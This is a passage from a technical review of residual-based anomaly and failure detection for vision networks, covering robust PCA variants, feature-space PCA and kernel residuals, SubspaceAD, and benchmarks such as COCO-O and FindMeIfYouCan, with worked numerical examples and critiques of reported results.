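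Vaswani and colleagues report that, on videos where objects repeatedly stop and start, ReProCS did better than every other method that makes no further assumptions. The first part of the video still has to meet the stricter limit, so a phone held from the first frame could become part of the background.

### Poses that match the background

An unusual pose leaves a residual only where the body differs in brightness from what it covers. If the arm in the 2016 example were in a sleeve as grey as the seat, it would leave almost no residual, although the pose would be just as hard for the network.

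Converting the video to greyscale, as the Budapest group did, makes such matches more common. With the usual weights for red, green and blue, a red pixel of (150, 40, 40) and a grey pixel of (73, 73, 73) both become about 73, so a bright red sleeve can disappear against a grey seat.

One repair uses the fact that objects form connected regions. DECOLOR, introduced in *Moving Object Detection by Detecting Contiguous Outliers in the Low-Rank Representation* (2011), marks each pixel as either object or background. In the form given by *COROLA* (2015), a later method that builds on it, DECOLOR minimises the sum of three costs while keeping the rank of $L$ below a set limit:

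- half the squared error of every pixel marked as background
- a charge $\beta$ for every pixel marked as object
- a charge $\gamma$ for every pair of neighbouring pixels with different marks.

If $\beta = 50$ and $\gamma = 20$, the penalty for marking an isolated pixel is 50 + 4 × 20 = 130, so DECOLOR marks it only if its deviation exceeds about 16 grey levels. This suppresses scattered noise. If a pixel matches the background exactly but all four neighbours are marked, the penalty is 80 for leaving it unmarked and 50 for marking it, so DECOLOR marks it anyway.

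A matching patch of 2 × 2 pixels stays open, however, because the penalty is 200 for filling it and 160 for leaving it. Contiguity can therefore complete an arm that is mostly visible but cannot reveal one that matches the seat throughout.

DECOLOR's developers call its performance in their experiments satisfactory, but say it may mistake stationary objects and large textureless regions for background. It needs all the frames at once, and its result depends on the starting guess. *COROLA* adds that with a moving camera, DECOLOR handles only short videos with small movements.

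*Robust Principal Component Completion* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the model. Robust PCA adds $S$ to the background, but a real object hides the background. An object pixel with value 50 over a background of 45 therefore appears in $S$ as 5, and a later threshold may discard it.

Robust principal component completion (RPCC) estimates the probability that each pixel shows an object instead of the background. Background pixels have to match the low-rank part apart from a little added noise, while object pixels can take any value. As the noise variance approaches zero, every probability moves to 0 or 1, so the output needs no threshold. The user still has to choose the variance, and if it is too small, RPCC marks every pixel as object.

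Wang and colleagues tested RPCC on four colour videos of 50 frames each, with correct object masks drawn by hand. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of marked pixels that are correct with the share of object pixels found. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Video | Standard robust PCA | Best other rival | RPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Turnpike | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
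| Crossroad | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Bus station | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.64 |

The comparison gives RPCC an advantage because Wang and colleagues tuned it on the same four videos using the correct masks, while the other methods' scores are averages over every possible threshold, including useless ones. They acknowledge that RPCC may not beat another method at that method's best threshold. On the turnpike video, RPCC marked 7.7% of background pixels as object, slightly more than the average of 7.1% for standard robust PCA.

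The pictures are better evidence on objects that match the background's brightness. Three of the competing methods separated car windows or dark clothes poorly, while RPCC separated both clearly. RPCC still cannot detect an object whose colour matches the background exactly. Its mask also discards the size of each deviation, so a score that counts marked pixels would be 13 times as high for the sleeve as for the phone, instead of about twice as high.

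### Faint changes and unfamiliar images that fit too well

A faint change across the whole image breaks the assumption that deviations are sparse. If all 10,000 pixels are off by 5, a program that allows for noise and ignores entries below 9 leaves $S$ empty. In the exact program with the usual weight of 0.01, putting the change in $S$ adds 0.01 × 50,000 = 500 to the objective, while putting it in $L$ adds at most 5 × √10,000 = 500. The change can therefore end up in $L$ as one more shared pattern.

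Large changes can also leave no residual. The two-pixel image that was far too bright left none, yet brightening alone made the classifier that Guérin and colleagues tested less accurate. A completely black frame also has a residual of zero if no mean was subtracted, because setting the amount of every pattern to zero reproduces it exactly. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by altering an image so that it misleads a network but still leaves a small residual.

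Studies of autoencoders show that non-linear methods have this problem too. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers, called the bottleneck, and rebuilds the image from them. Its reconstruction error is a non-linear counterpart of the projection residual. An autoencoder trained on one kind of image may still rebuild other kinds well, because it learns a way of producing images that can extend to kinds it was not trained on. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) proposes that some unfamiliar images lie close to the set of images the network can produce, but far from the part of that set that the training images occupy.

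The paper trains autoencoders on one handwritten digit at a time and uses the reconstruction error to separate that digit from the other nine. In its main results, the AUROC was 0.999 for the digit one but only 0.778 for the digit eight. Some unfamiliar digits had lower errors than many familiar ones, so no error threshold can separate the two groups.

Larger bottlenecks generally made this worse. For the digit two, the AUROC fell from 0.900 with four numbers in the bottleneck to 0.696 with 64 and 0.652 with 798, about one per pixel. At that size the network can learn to copy any image. Adding patterns to the low-rank part carries the same risk, because patterns that absorb shadows can also absorb unusual poses.

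The paper tries to fix this by adding the distance between an image's bottleneck values and their training average, which is similar to the score distance inside a PCA subspace. This raised the AUROC for the digit eight from 0.778 to 0.836. For the digit five, the AUROC rose from 0.807 to 0.944 with a bottleneck of 32 values but fell from 0.920 to 0.802 with a bottleneck of two.

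## Residuals computed from network features instead of pixels

Pixel residuals are sensitive to shadows and camera movement because they compare brightness at fixed positions. A neural network converts an image into numbers, called features, at each layer. Features from later layers depend more on shapes and textures than on any one pixel, so a residual computed from them may avoid some of the false alarms that shadows and camera movement cause. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, averages its last set of features over all positions in the image, which leaves 2,048 numbers. Shifting the image by one pixel should change these numbers very little, even if it produces a large pixel residual.

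Features are also closer than pixels to what the network uses. ResNet-50 computes its class scores from those 2,048 numbers alone, so a bright sleeve that leaves them unchanged can't affect the output and needs no warning. But if the network computes the same features for an unfamiliar object as for a familiar one, the residual won't reveal the error. This advantage also disappears if the features come from a different network than the one being monitored, as they do in some of the methods below.

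The basic procedure has four steps:

1. **Extract.** Run the reference images through a trained network and record the feature vector $h$ of each one at a chosen layer.
2. **Fit.** Compute the mean feature vector $\mu$ and use PCA to find the leading directions $U$, keeping enough of them to explain a set share of the variance, such as 90% or 99%.
3. **Project.** Project $h - \mu$ for a new image onto those directions.
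4. **Measure.** Use the length of what is left over as the score.

The projection residual described earlier can also be computed from a network's features instead of pixels. The fit is usually ordinary PCA, which does not separate out a sparse part.

### Early results depended on the layer

Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, called this residual highly effective, but their results varied greatly between layers. In one test, they trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tried to detect photographs of house numbers. Going by the labels in their results, the plain PCA residual had an AUROC of 0.967 at the layer nearest the output, 0.485 (no better than chance) at a layer further in, and 0.772 at the deepest one tested. Only the first of these exceeded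 the 0.934 reached by the classifier's own confidence scores.

They also tried kernel PCA, a non-linear version of PCA. It was more consistent, at 0.939, 0.924 and 0.985. However, they chose the settings of both methods using another collection of unfamiliar images, and someone building a warning system may not have a suitable one.

These scores, like the others below from before 2025, come from older networks. They show why the methods changed but are weak evidence of what is possible now.

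### Why familiar images can leave large residuals

The plain residual worked poorly on the harder task of separating ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, from four other image collections: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures. *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2023 conference paper by Guan, Liu and colleagues, tested it using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K and found that the residuals of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped heavily.

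To explain this, they wrote the residual's length as a product:

$$e = \|h - \mu\| \sin\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $h - \mu$ and the subspace. The angle behaves as expected and tends to be larger for unfamiliar images. But the other factor, the distance from the mean, tends to be larger for familiar images, and the two effects partly cancel.

Suppose a familiar image is 20 units from the mean at an angle of 30°, and an unfamiliar one is 12 units away at 50°. Their residuals are 10 and 9.2, so the familiar image looks slightly more unusual. Guan and colleagues do not explain why unfamiliar images stay closer to the mean.

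To correct this, they divided the residual by the length of the whole feature vector, $r = e/\|h\|$. If the two vectors have lengths of 25 and 16, the scores become 0.40 and 0.57, which is the right order. On real images the overlap was still considerable, so they combined $r$ with a second score.

That second score, the energy score, comes from the class scores $f_c$ before the network rescales them to add up to 1. The rescaling discards their overall level. With two classes, raw scores of (10, 2) and (3, −5) both give the first class a probability of 99.97%, although the network responded much more strongly in the first case. The logarithm of $\sum_c \exp(f_c)$ preserves this difference, giving about 10 and 3. The combined score is

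$$D = (1 - r)\,\log \sum_c \exp(f_c),$$

and a low value means that the image is probably unfamiliar.

Papers in this field report both AUROC and FPR95. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that pass as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of normal images. The name is confusing for a warning system, where this is the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Adding the residual raised the energy score's average AUROC across the four collections from 0.862 to 0.888 and lowered its average miss rate from 58.4% to 49.5%. Textures accounted for about three fifths of the AUROC gain. On Places, the miss rate fell only from 64.9% to 64.1%.

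Guan and colleagues got their best result by adding the PCA residual to ReAct, a stronger method that clips large feature values before computing the energy score. The residual raised ReAct's AUROC from 0.930 to 0.958 and lowered its miss rate from 31.4% to 18.7%. Because ReAct already performed well without the residual, the combined result doesn't show how well PCA residuals perform on their own.

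### Kernel PCA

In *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024) suggested another reason for the overlap: no flat subspace separates the two groups of features well. They transformed the features before applying PCA.

They first scale each feature vector to length 1, giving $z$, which removes the differences in length that Guan and colleagues had found. They then replace $z$ with several thousand numbers of the form $\cos(z^{\top}\omega_i + u_i)$, where $\omega_i$ and $u_i$ are random but the same for every image. With suitable scaling, the inner product of two transformed vectors is approximately the Gaussian kernel:

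$$k(z_1, z_2) = e^{-\gamma\|z_1 - z_2\|^2}.$$

The Gaussian kernel makes distant images nearly perpendicular. With $\gamma = 3$, its value is 0.74 for two vectors with a squared distance of 0.1 and 0.05 for two with a squared distance of 1. If an image is far from every reference image, no mixture of their patterns can reproduce it, so its residual is large. Scaling the features to length 1 is essential, because the kernel performed very badly on the original features.

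The table gives averages over the same four collections, again with ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K.

| Score | AUROC | Miss rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Residual after scaling to length 1 | 0.839 | 58.4% |
| Residual after scaling and Gaussian kernel | 0.875 | 48.6% |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.850 | 54.0% |
| Energy | 0.862 | 58.4% |
| Energy with normalised PCA residual | 0.888 | 49.5% |
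| Energy with Gaussian kernel residual | 0.926 | 32.7% |
| ReAct | 0.930 | 31.4% |
| ReAct with normalised PCA residual | 0.958 | 18.7% |
| ReAct with Gaussian kernel residual | 0.960 | 17.7% |

The kernel residual alone works better than the energy score, and combining the two helps a lot. But once ReAct is included, the kernel residual is hardly better than the simpler residual of Guan and colleagues. These results are averages, and performance varies widely between collections. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the kernel residual alone missed 9% of the Textures images but 73% of the Places images.

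The kernel residual's clearest advantage is over the nearest-neighbour method, which has to store the features of all 1.28 million training images. Fang and colleagues report that that method needs about 20 GiB of storage and 16 milliseconds per image, compared with 29 MiB and less than 0.1 milliseconds for the kernel residual.

### Looking more closely at the discarded directions

Two later methods also use the directions that PCA discards. Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, randomly disturb the part of the feature vector that lies in those directions and measure how far the vector moves. Let $U_\perp$ contain the discarded directions and let $A$ be a random matrix that mixes and rescales them. After one disturbance, the vector has moved by

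$$\|(A - I)\,U_\perp^{\top}(h - \mu)\|.$$

The entries of $U_\perp^{\top}(h - \mu)$ are the coordinates of the projection residual along the discarded directions, so the score is a randomly reweighted length of that residual. If the residual is zero, so is the score, and for the same $A$, doubling the residual doubles the score. There is no obvious reason for this score to work much better than the plain residual.

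Huang and colleagues nevertheless report an AUROC of 1.000 and a miss rate of 0% on photographs of skin diseases. Those figures need independent confirmation, because the same table contains an impossible combination. For the test without any disturbance, they report an AUROC of 0.998 and a miss rate of 42%. The miss rate is measured at the threshold where 5% of normal images trigger an alarm, so 42% of unfamiliar images score below those 5%. At least 2.1% of all pairs of one unfamiliar and one normal image are therefore in the wrong order, and the AUROC can't be higher than 0.979.

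Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Out of Distribution Samples using Class Centered Residual Energy*, change what the residual is measured from. When a reference set contains several classes, much of its variance comes from differences between the class averages, so PCA keeps the directions that connect them. An image halfway between two classes can then have a residual of zero.

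For example, suppose that two classes have average features of (−10, 0) and (10, 0), and that images within each class vary only slightly, along the second axis. PCA with one direction keeps the first axis, so an image with features (0, 0) has a residual of zero. Subtracting the class averages first leaves variation only along the second axis, so PCA keeps that axis instead, and the same image has a residual of 10 from either class.

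Gul and colleagues fit one set of directions to the variation in features within classes, then score the part of an input's features that lies outside the leading directions. They also check how well this residual agrees with the classifier's weights for the class. They report consistent improvements in AUROC and miss rate with both convolutional and transformer networks. Their method needs class labels, which an ordinary video of a driver doesn't have.

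### SubspaceAD and factory defects

The plain residual works much better when the reference set is narrow. *SubspaceAD* (Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) uses it to find defects in factory products, with a separate subspace for each type of product. It takes features from DINOv2-G, the largest version of DINOv2, without further training.

The method resizes each photograph to 672 × 672 pixels, which DINOv2-G divides into a 48 × 48 grid of patches. It then averages each patch's features from layers 22 to 28 into a vector of 1,536 numbers. These middle layers preserve more local detail than the last ones. On VisA with four reference images, they gave an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.893 for the last layer alone.

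To fit the subspace, Lendering and colleagues take one, two or four normal photographs and add 30 randomly rotated copies of each. With one photograph, this gives 31 images and about 71,000 patch vectors. PCA keeps the fewest directions that explain 99% of the vectors' variance. The method scores each patch of a new photograph by its squared projection residual, then averages the highest 1% of these scores, or about 23 patches, to score the photograph.

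The table compares the AUROC for whole photographs with that of two methods that store patches from normal images and look for the nearest match.

| Method | MVTec, one normal image | VisA, one normal image | MVTec, four normal images | VisA, four normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.834 | 0.799 | 0.888 | 0.853 |
| AnomalyDINO | 0.966 | 0.874 | 0.977 | 0.926 |
| SubspaceAD | 0.971 | 0.932 | 0.980 | 0.947 |

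SubspaceAD's lead over AnomalyDINO on MVTec is too small to mean much, since its one-image result had a standard deviation of 0.009 across different choices of image. Its lead on VisA is much larger. With all the normal training images, AnomalyDINO scored slightly higher on MVTec (0.995 against 0.992) and slightly lower on VisA (0.976 against 0.982).

The anomalies in both collections are scratches, stains and broken parts. Neither collection has a pose network or object detector whose errors the score could predict, so these results are only indirect evidence that the score can warn of such errors. But they do show that a plain feature residual can detect small local anomalies when all the reference images show the same kind of thing. Images from a camera fixed inside a car come closer to meeting that condition than the images used with a 1,000-category classifier.

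Computing residuals from features doesn't solve every problem with pixel residuals. Lendering and colleagues note that harmless shadows or debris can still trigger false alarms if they were absent from the reference images. Performance also varied by product. With one reference image, the AUROC was 1.000 for bottles but only 0.804 for one type of macaroni, whose normal samples vary widely.

Scoring each patch separately creates another weakness. If a transistor is missing from a circuit board, SubspaceAD may not flag the defect, because the exposed board can look like normal board. It could miss an unusual body pose for the same reason. When someone crosses their arms, each patch shows ordinary sleeve or skin, but the arrangement of the patches might confuse a pose network.

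The rotated copies also make the method treat rotation as normal, which suits most products because their rotation is harmless. But a transistor mounted at the wrong angle is defective, so Lendering and colleagues do not rotate the transistor images. When they tested rotated copies anyway, the AUROC for transistors with one reference image fell from 0.966 to 0.891. For a driver-monitoring system, adding mirrored frames to the reference set could similarly hide a left-right reversal.

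The method took about 300 milliseconds per image, or roughly three frames per second, on an H100, a powerful data-centre processor. Computing the features took most of that time. Smaller versions of DINOv2 are faster but less accurate.

### One subspace for each kind of patch

A single subspace has to cover every part of the image. The view through a car window changes constantly, so PCA would keep many directions to describe it. If a patch on the driver's sleeve changes along one of those directions, the change leaves no residual, even though sleeves don't normally change that way.

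Pröll and Hegenbart (2026), in *One Subspace Is Not Enough*, address this with LocalSubspaceAD. It uses k-means clustering to sort the reference patches into up to 128 groups with similar features, then fits a separate PCA to each group. The score of a new patch is its smallest squared residual across all the groups:

$$s(x) = \min_k \|(x - \mu_k) - B_k B_k^{\top}(x - \mu_k)\|^2,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the mean of group $k$ and the columns of $B_k$ are its leading directions. A patch therefore gets a high score only if no group can explain it. The original SubspaceAD needed about 940 of the 1,536 directions to explain 99% of the variance, while the median group needed about 312, so each group allows far less variation.

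Pröll and Hegenbart ran both methods on the same reference images, selected at random ten times. Averaged over one, two and four reference images, the AUROC increased by 0.012 on MVTec, 0.014 on VisA and 0.018 on Real-IAD, a third collection of industrial products. With one reference image, LocalSubspaceAD reached 0.973 on MVTec, 0.940 on VisA and 0.909 on Real-IAD.

On VisA, the AUROC rose by 0.028 for circuit boards and 0.020 for photographs with several copies of an object, but fell by 0.007 for photographs of a single object. This is the pattern we would expect if the explanation is correct. A car interior, with its window, seat, wheel and driver, seems more like the circuit boards, although these tests don't show how large the gain would be.

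Grouping similar patches accounts for only part of the improvement. With four reference images from VisA, assigning patches to groups at random raised the AUROC by 0.007, compared with 0.012 for k-means. The k-means groups had a clearer advantage in locating the defects.

In a separate test on VisA, using two groups instead of one lowered the AUROC from 0.941 to 0.918. Pröll and Hegenbart attribute part of this drop to the scoring rule, which takes the lowest residual across groups. A large group with many directions can reproduce almost any patch, so it often gives the lowest residual even for patches that don't belong to it.

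### When the reference set contains unusual images

Ordinary PCA is adequate if someone has checked that the reference images are normal. Otherwise robustness matters, because unusual images among them can tilt the subspace towards themselves and leave small residuals. The reference images in the 2016 driver videos were unchecked, since each video served as its own reference set.

Lendering and colleagues tested SubspaceAD in a similar situation, which they call batched zero-shot detection. They fitted the subspace to all the unlabelled test photographs of a product, including the defective ones, and then scored the same photographs. The AUROC was 0.966 on MVTec and 0.941 on VisA. Both are close to the results with one clean reference image, and the VisA result is slightly better.

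About 70% of the MVTec test photographs show a defect, but most defects cover only a small part of the photograph, so most patches are still normal. If the defects also differ from one another, none of them adds much variance in any one direction, and ordinary PCA can leave those directions out.

A recurring defect is more dangerous. Suppose the normal patches have a total variance of 100, and a defect shifts a patch by 10 units in a direction in which normal patches never vary. If the defect affects a share $q$ of patches, independently of their normal variation, it adds variance $100\,q(1-q)$ in that direction. At $q = 0.5\%$, this is about 0.5% of the total, and PCA can discard the direction. At $q = 2\%$, it is about 1.9%. Together, the discarded directions can contain at most 1% of the total, so PCA has to keep this one, and the defect leaves no residual.

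Robust PCA could help in such cases. The whole-image version, outlier pursuit, suits features better than the pixel version, because an unusual image may change every number in its feature vector. Lendering and colleagues used only ordinary PCA in their batched test, so their results don't show how much robust PCA would improve detection.

Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025), in *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, build a similar column-sparse term into the training of a classifier. Their problem is wrong labels in the training data, which distort the features that the network learns. For each batch of training images, they project the matrix of feature vectors $H$ onto its leading directions $Q$ and add a penalty for what remains:

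$$\lambda \sum_j \|(H - QQ^{\top}H)_j\|_2,$$

where the sum runs over the images in the batch. As in outlier pursuit, this penalty lets a few images keep large residuals while pushing the others towards zero. A second part of the training objective corrects for the wrong labels.

They tested the method with 10%, 30% and 50% of the CIFAR-10 labels changed at random, and with labels that contained human annotators' errors. They report that it clearly outperforms earlier detectors, especially when many labels are wrong.

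However, this is weak evidence about contaminated reference sets. A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" is still an ordinary photograph, so the experiment doesn't add unusual images. The final detector also scores inputs by their distance to the nearest training features, not by the residual. Unlike robust PCA, which keeps the data fixed and searches for a better split, this method uses an ordinary projection and changes the network until its features fit. A gross outlier in a batch could still tilt $Q$.

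A more direct test would apply outlier pursuit to the features of a driver video. With one vector of 1,536 numbers per frame instead of 307,200 pixels, the matrix would have 200 times fewer rows, and each full SVD would take about 200 times less computation. Even in the best case, the theoretical guarantee holds only if at most about 7% of the frames are unusual, so it would not cover an activity that takes up a tenth of the video. It would cover a movement lasting 2% of the video only if three or fewer patterns can describe all the normal frames. Outlier pursuit may still work outside these limits, as it did in the four-pixel example, but this would need to be tested on real drivers.

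## Whether unusual inputs are the ones the network gets wrong

SubspaceAD detects scratches and stains, but a warning for a pose network has to flag frames where the network's pose estimate is wrong. A residual score can do that only if the network fails much more often on unusual frames than on ordinary ones.

### Four kinds of frame

The network can read both usual and unusual frames correctly or wrongly. Suppose a video has 10,000 frames, of which 1,000 are unusual, and the network misreads 500. Suppose also that the residual flags all 1,000 unusual frames and no others. Its value as a warning of failure still depends on how many of the 500 misread frames are among the 1,000 it flags.

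| Misread unusual frames | Misread usual frames | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 80% | 6.3% | 0.87 |
| 150 | 350 | 30% | 8.9% | 0.61 |
| 50 | 450 | 10% | 10% | 0.50 |

If the network misreads 50 unusual frames, it fails equally often on both kinds of frame, so the alarm doesn't help predict failures. If it misreads 150, it fails on 15% of the unusual frames and about 4% of the usual ones, which makes an unusual frame almost four times as likely to be misread. The alarm still misses 70% of the failures, because usual frames are nine times as common as unusual ones.

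In general, if a share $u$ of frames are unusual, and the network fails on a share $a$ of those and a share $b$ of the others, a perfect detector of unusual frames catches this share of the failures:

$$\frac{ua}{ua + (1-u)b}.$$

When 10% of frames are unusual, the alarm catches half of the failures only if the network fails nine times as often on unusual frames as on usual ones. It catches 80% only if the network fails 36 times as often. The frame in the 2016 worked example was both unusual and misread, but one frame is not enough to estimate this ratio.

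### The test that would settle it

Someone with a driver video, a pose network and a robust PCA solver could measure the connection directly:

1. Draw a random sample of frames from many drivers, including frames with small residuals, and mark the joints by hand.
2. Run the pose network and count a frame as failed if a wrist or elbow is too far from its mark, for example by more than half the length of the head.
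3. Rank the frames by residual score, then compute the AUROC for failure and the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate.
4. Do the same with the network's own joint scores.
5. Fit one model that predicts failure from the joint scores alone and another that also uses the residual, then compare them on drivers that neither model has used.

For an object detector, missed objects would take the place of joint errors.

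The last step matters because a residual could predict failures well and still add little to the joint scores. Suppose there are 100 failures, and at a 5% false-alarm rate the joint scores catch 60 and the residual catches 50. If the joint scores already catch 45 of the residual's 50, using both alarms catches only five more failures and could almost double the false alarms. Lowering the threshold on the joint scores might catch the same five. But if the residual catches 30 failures that the joint scores miss, the two together catch 90.

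The test would not need a very large sample. If the network fails on 5% of frames, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 100 failures. If the frames were independent, a 60% detection rate among those failures would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Frames from the same driver are not independent, so the true uncertainty would be larger.

A limited search found no study that tested whether inputs with large robust PCA residuals are the ones the network gets wrong. The closest evidence comes from studies of projection residuals computed from object detectors' features.

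### Missed people in ordinary photographs

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested how well several scores predict that a detector will miss a person. They ran the object detector YOLOv8 on 2,693 photographs from COCO with 10,777 marked people. A person counted as found if YOLOv8 drew a box with a confidence of at least 0.5, and the overlap between that box and the marked one was at least half of their combined area. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people. A photograph counted as a failure if the detector missed at least one person in it.

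One of the scores was a PCA residual, which they call ViM (virtual-logit matching). They fitted 100 directions to the detector's features at each of three scales, using only training photographs in which the detector had found everyone. The score was the length of the residual after projection onto those directions. They also measured unusualness with two other scores, the distance to the fifth-nearest training photograph and GRAM, which checked whether correlations between features fell outside their range in training.

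Knowledge-guided failure prediction (KGFP) compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network that preceded DINOv2. It condenses each set of features to a list of 64 numbers and computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Training raises the cosine for photographs in which the detector found everyone and lowers it for those in which it missed someone. The alarm goes off when the cosine is below 0.843. Two random lists of 64 numbers typically have a cosine within about 0.125 of zero, so the alarm should go off if an unfamiliar photograph makes either list effectively random.

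The table gives results for ordinary COCO photographs and averages for COCO-O, a collection of cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and scenes in bad weather. The last two columns show the share of people the detector found in the images left after the system discarded those with a warning.

| Score | AUROC, COCO | AUROC, COCO-O | People found, COCO | People found, COCO-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
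| No warning | – | – | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| GRAM | 0.525 | 0.524 | 65.4% | 29.8% |
| PCA residual (ViM) | 0.533 | 0.662 | 65.5% | 32.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.543 | 0.689 | 65.1% | 32.8% |
| KGFP | 0.929 | 0.803 | 84.5% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the PCA residual was barely better than chance at predicting when the network would miss people. Zimmermann and colleagues say this is expected, because a network can fail on familiar images that contain nothing new.

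Crowds may explain much of the result. The photographs contain four people on average. If the detector found each person independently with a probability of 64.3%, it would miss someone in 36% of photographs with one person, 83% of those with four and 99% of those with ten. A photograph of ten people is not very unusual in a collection like this, so it need not have a large residual, but the detector will probably miss someone in it.

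By the same arithmetic, a rough count of the people in a photograph might also predict failure well, which makes KGFP's 0.929 less impressive. Zimmermann and colleagues did not test such a count. They also did not test the detector's own confidence scores, so their results don't show how much any of the methods adds beyond those scores.

KGFP was also trained on information that the three measures of unusualness lacked: labels for about 57,700 photographs showing whether the detector had missed anyone. Classifiers trained on the same labels with only DINO's features raised the share of people found to 69.1%. Adding the detector's features raised it to 83.7%, and replacing that classifier's output with the angle added only 0.8 percentage points. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining failure labels with the detector's own features.

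### Where the residual did better

The PCA residual was more useful on COCO-O, where its AUROC rose from 0.533 to 0.662. We would expect this if unusual and misread images coincide more often when some images are very unlike the training set. On sketches, discarding images with large residuals raised the share of people found from 24.9% to 34.1%, compared with 29.5% for KGFP. Across COCO-O, the DINO classifiers averaged 30.0% even though they were trained on failure labels, while the residual averaged 32.4% without them. What a classifier learns about failures on ordinary photographs may not carry over to new kinds of image.

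The result for rain, snow and fog is more relevant to driving but much weaker. Discarding photographs with large residuals raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 67.3%, while KGFP raised it to 71.4%.

The comparison of people found on COCO-O may also be unfair. Zimmermann and colleagues set each threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs, then used the same threshold on COCO-O. The rate there could have been quite different, and a method that discarded more photographs could look better for that reason alone, a problem AUROC doesn't have.

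No method made the detector reliable on these images. The paper's conclusion reports 85% for KGFP on both ordinary and new kinds of image, but its results give 34.2% for the new kinds. Even among the photographs that KGFP accepted, the detector missed about two thirds of the people.

### Objects that belong to no known class

A missed person belongs to a class the detector has learned. Images can also contain objects that belong to none of its classes, which the detector either mislabels or fails to detect. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that measures both errors.

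Montoya and colleagues started from an existing benchmark that used detectors trained on Pascal VOC or on BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. Its test images came from COCO and OpenImages and were supposed to contain none of the classes the detectors were trained to recognize, so any box drawn on them would be wrong. Montoya and colleagues found people and dining tables in some of the images and removed those images by hand. They also found that one detector drew no boxes on 59% of the images in one test set. The old benchmark scored only boxes, so those images had no effect on the results.

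The new benchmark has 7,767 images in three groups. For detectors trained on Pascal VOC, "near" objects resemble a known class, as a zebra resembles a horse, and "far" objects do not. The "farther" group is for testing detectors trained on BDD100K. Its images look even less like the training images.

The benchmark records one of three outcomes for each labelled object: the detector draws a box around it that the warning score flags as unknown, draws a box that passes as a known class, or draws no matching box. Each method's threshold lets 95% of boxes on familiar images pass.

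The table compares three scores on a standard Faster R-CNN detector. Confidence is the probability of the most likely class, and GEN is a score computed from all the class probabilities. ViM combines the PCA residual with the class scores, so its results do not come from the residual alone.

| Test images | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, GEN | AUROC, ViM | Objects ViM flags | Objects that pass as known |
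|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, near | 0.738 | 0.874 | 0.757 | 6.3% | 38.3% |
| COCO, far | 0.773 | 0.845 | 0.778 | 2.6% | 17.9% |
| OpenImages, near | 0.705 | 0.828 | 0.730 | 4.1% | 30.6% |
| OpenImages, far | 0.754 | 0.837 | 0.749 | 1.1% | 11.7% |
| COCO, farther | 0.800 | 0.788 | 0.914 | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| OpenImages, farther | 0.812 | 0.796 | 0.916 | 3.3% | 0.7% |

On near and far objects, ViM was about as good as plain confidence and clearly worse than GEN, which needs no PCA. On farther images, ViM beat both by more than 0.1. A feature residual may therefore add most to a detector's own scores when the images differ greatly from its training set.

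But the same table shows that a method can have a high AUROC and still miss most of the unusual objects. On COCO, ViM had a higher AUROC for farther objects than for near ones (0.914 against 0.757), yet it flagged a smaller share of the farther objects. The detector had drawn a matching box around only 5% of them, compared with about 45% of the near ones. ViM flagged nearly four fifths of the farther objects that had boxes, but it scores only boxes, so it couldn't flag the other 95%.

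RT-DETR, a more recent detector, drew boxes around more of the farther objects. With a different feature score, the Mahalanobis distance, it reached an AUROC of 0.991 on farther COCO images but flagged only 25% of the unknown objects.

The groups differ in training data as well as distance, because the farther objects come with a different training collection. A detector trained only on road scenes may draw fewer boxes on any photograph of a kitchen or a zoo. The figures also depend on the confidence threshold for drawing boxes, since more objects could be flagged at a lower threshold. Some unknown objects have no labels, so a correct warning about one counts as an error.

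### When ordinary errors count too

For the AUROC figures in this benchmark, every box on a familiar image counts as correct. This means nobody has to check the boxes, but it favours scores that detect unfamiliar images over scores that detect errors.

Suppose a detector draws 1,000 boxes on familiar images and gets 200 of them wrong, then draws 200 boxes on unfamiliar images and gets all of them wrong. A residual gives every box on an unfamiliar image a higher score than every box on a familiar one, but orders the boxes on familiar images at random. A second score, based on confidence, ranks a wrong box above a correct one 80% of the time, but ranks wrong boxes on unfamiliar images above wrong boxes on familiar ones only as often as chance would.

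| Target | AUROC, residual | AUROC, confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes on unfamiliar images | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Wrong boxes | 0.75 | 0.80 |

In this example, the residual is perfect at finding unfamiliar images but worse than confidence at finding errors. Half of the wrong boxes are on familiar images, where the residual is no better than chance at finding errors. It would be better than confidence only if more than 60% of the wrong boxes were on unfamiliar images.

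This matters for selective prediction, where a system decides which outputs to use and which to hold back. A wrong box on a familiar street still matters to the user. A camera fixed inside one car mostly records familiar scenes, so errors on those scenes could easily outnumber errors on unfamiliar ones.

### Checking a pose against the object's shape

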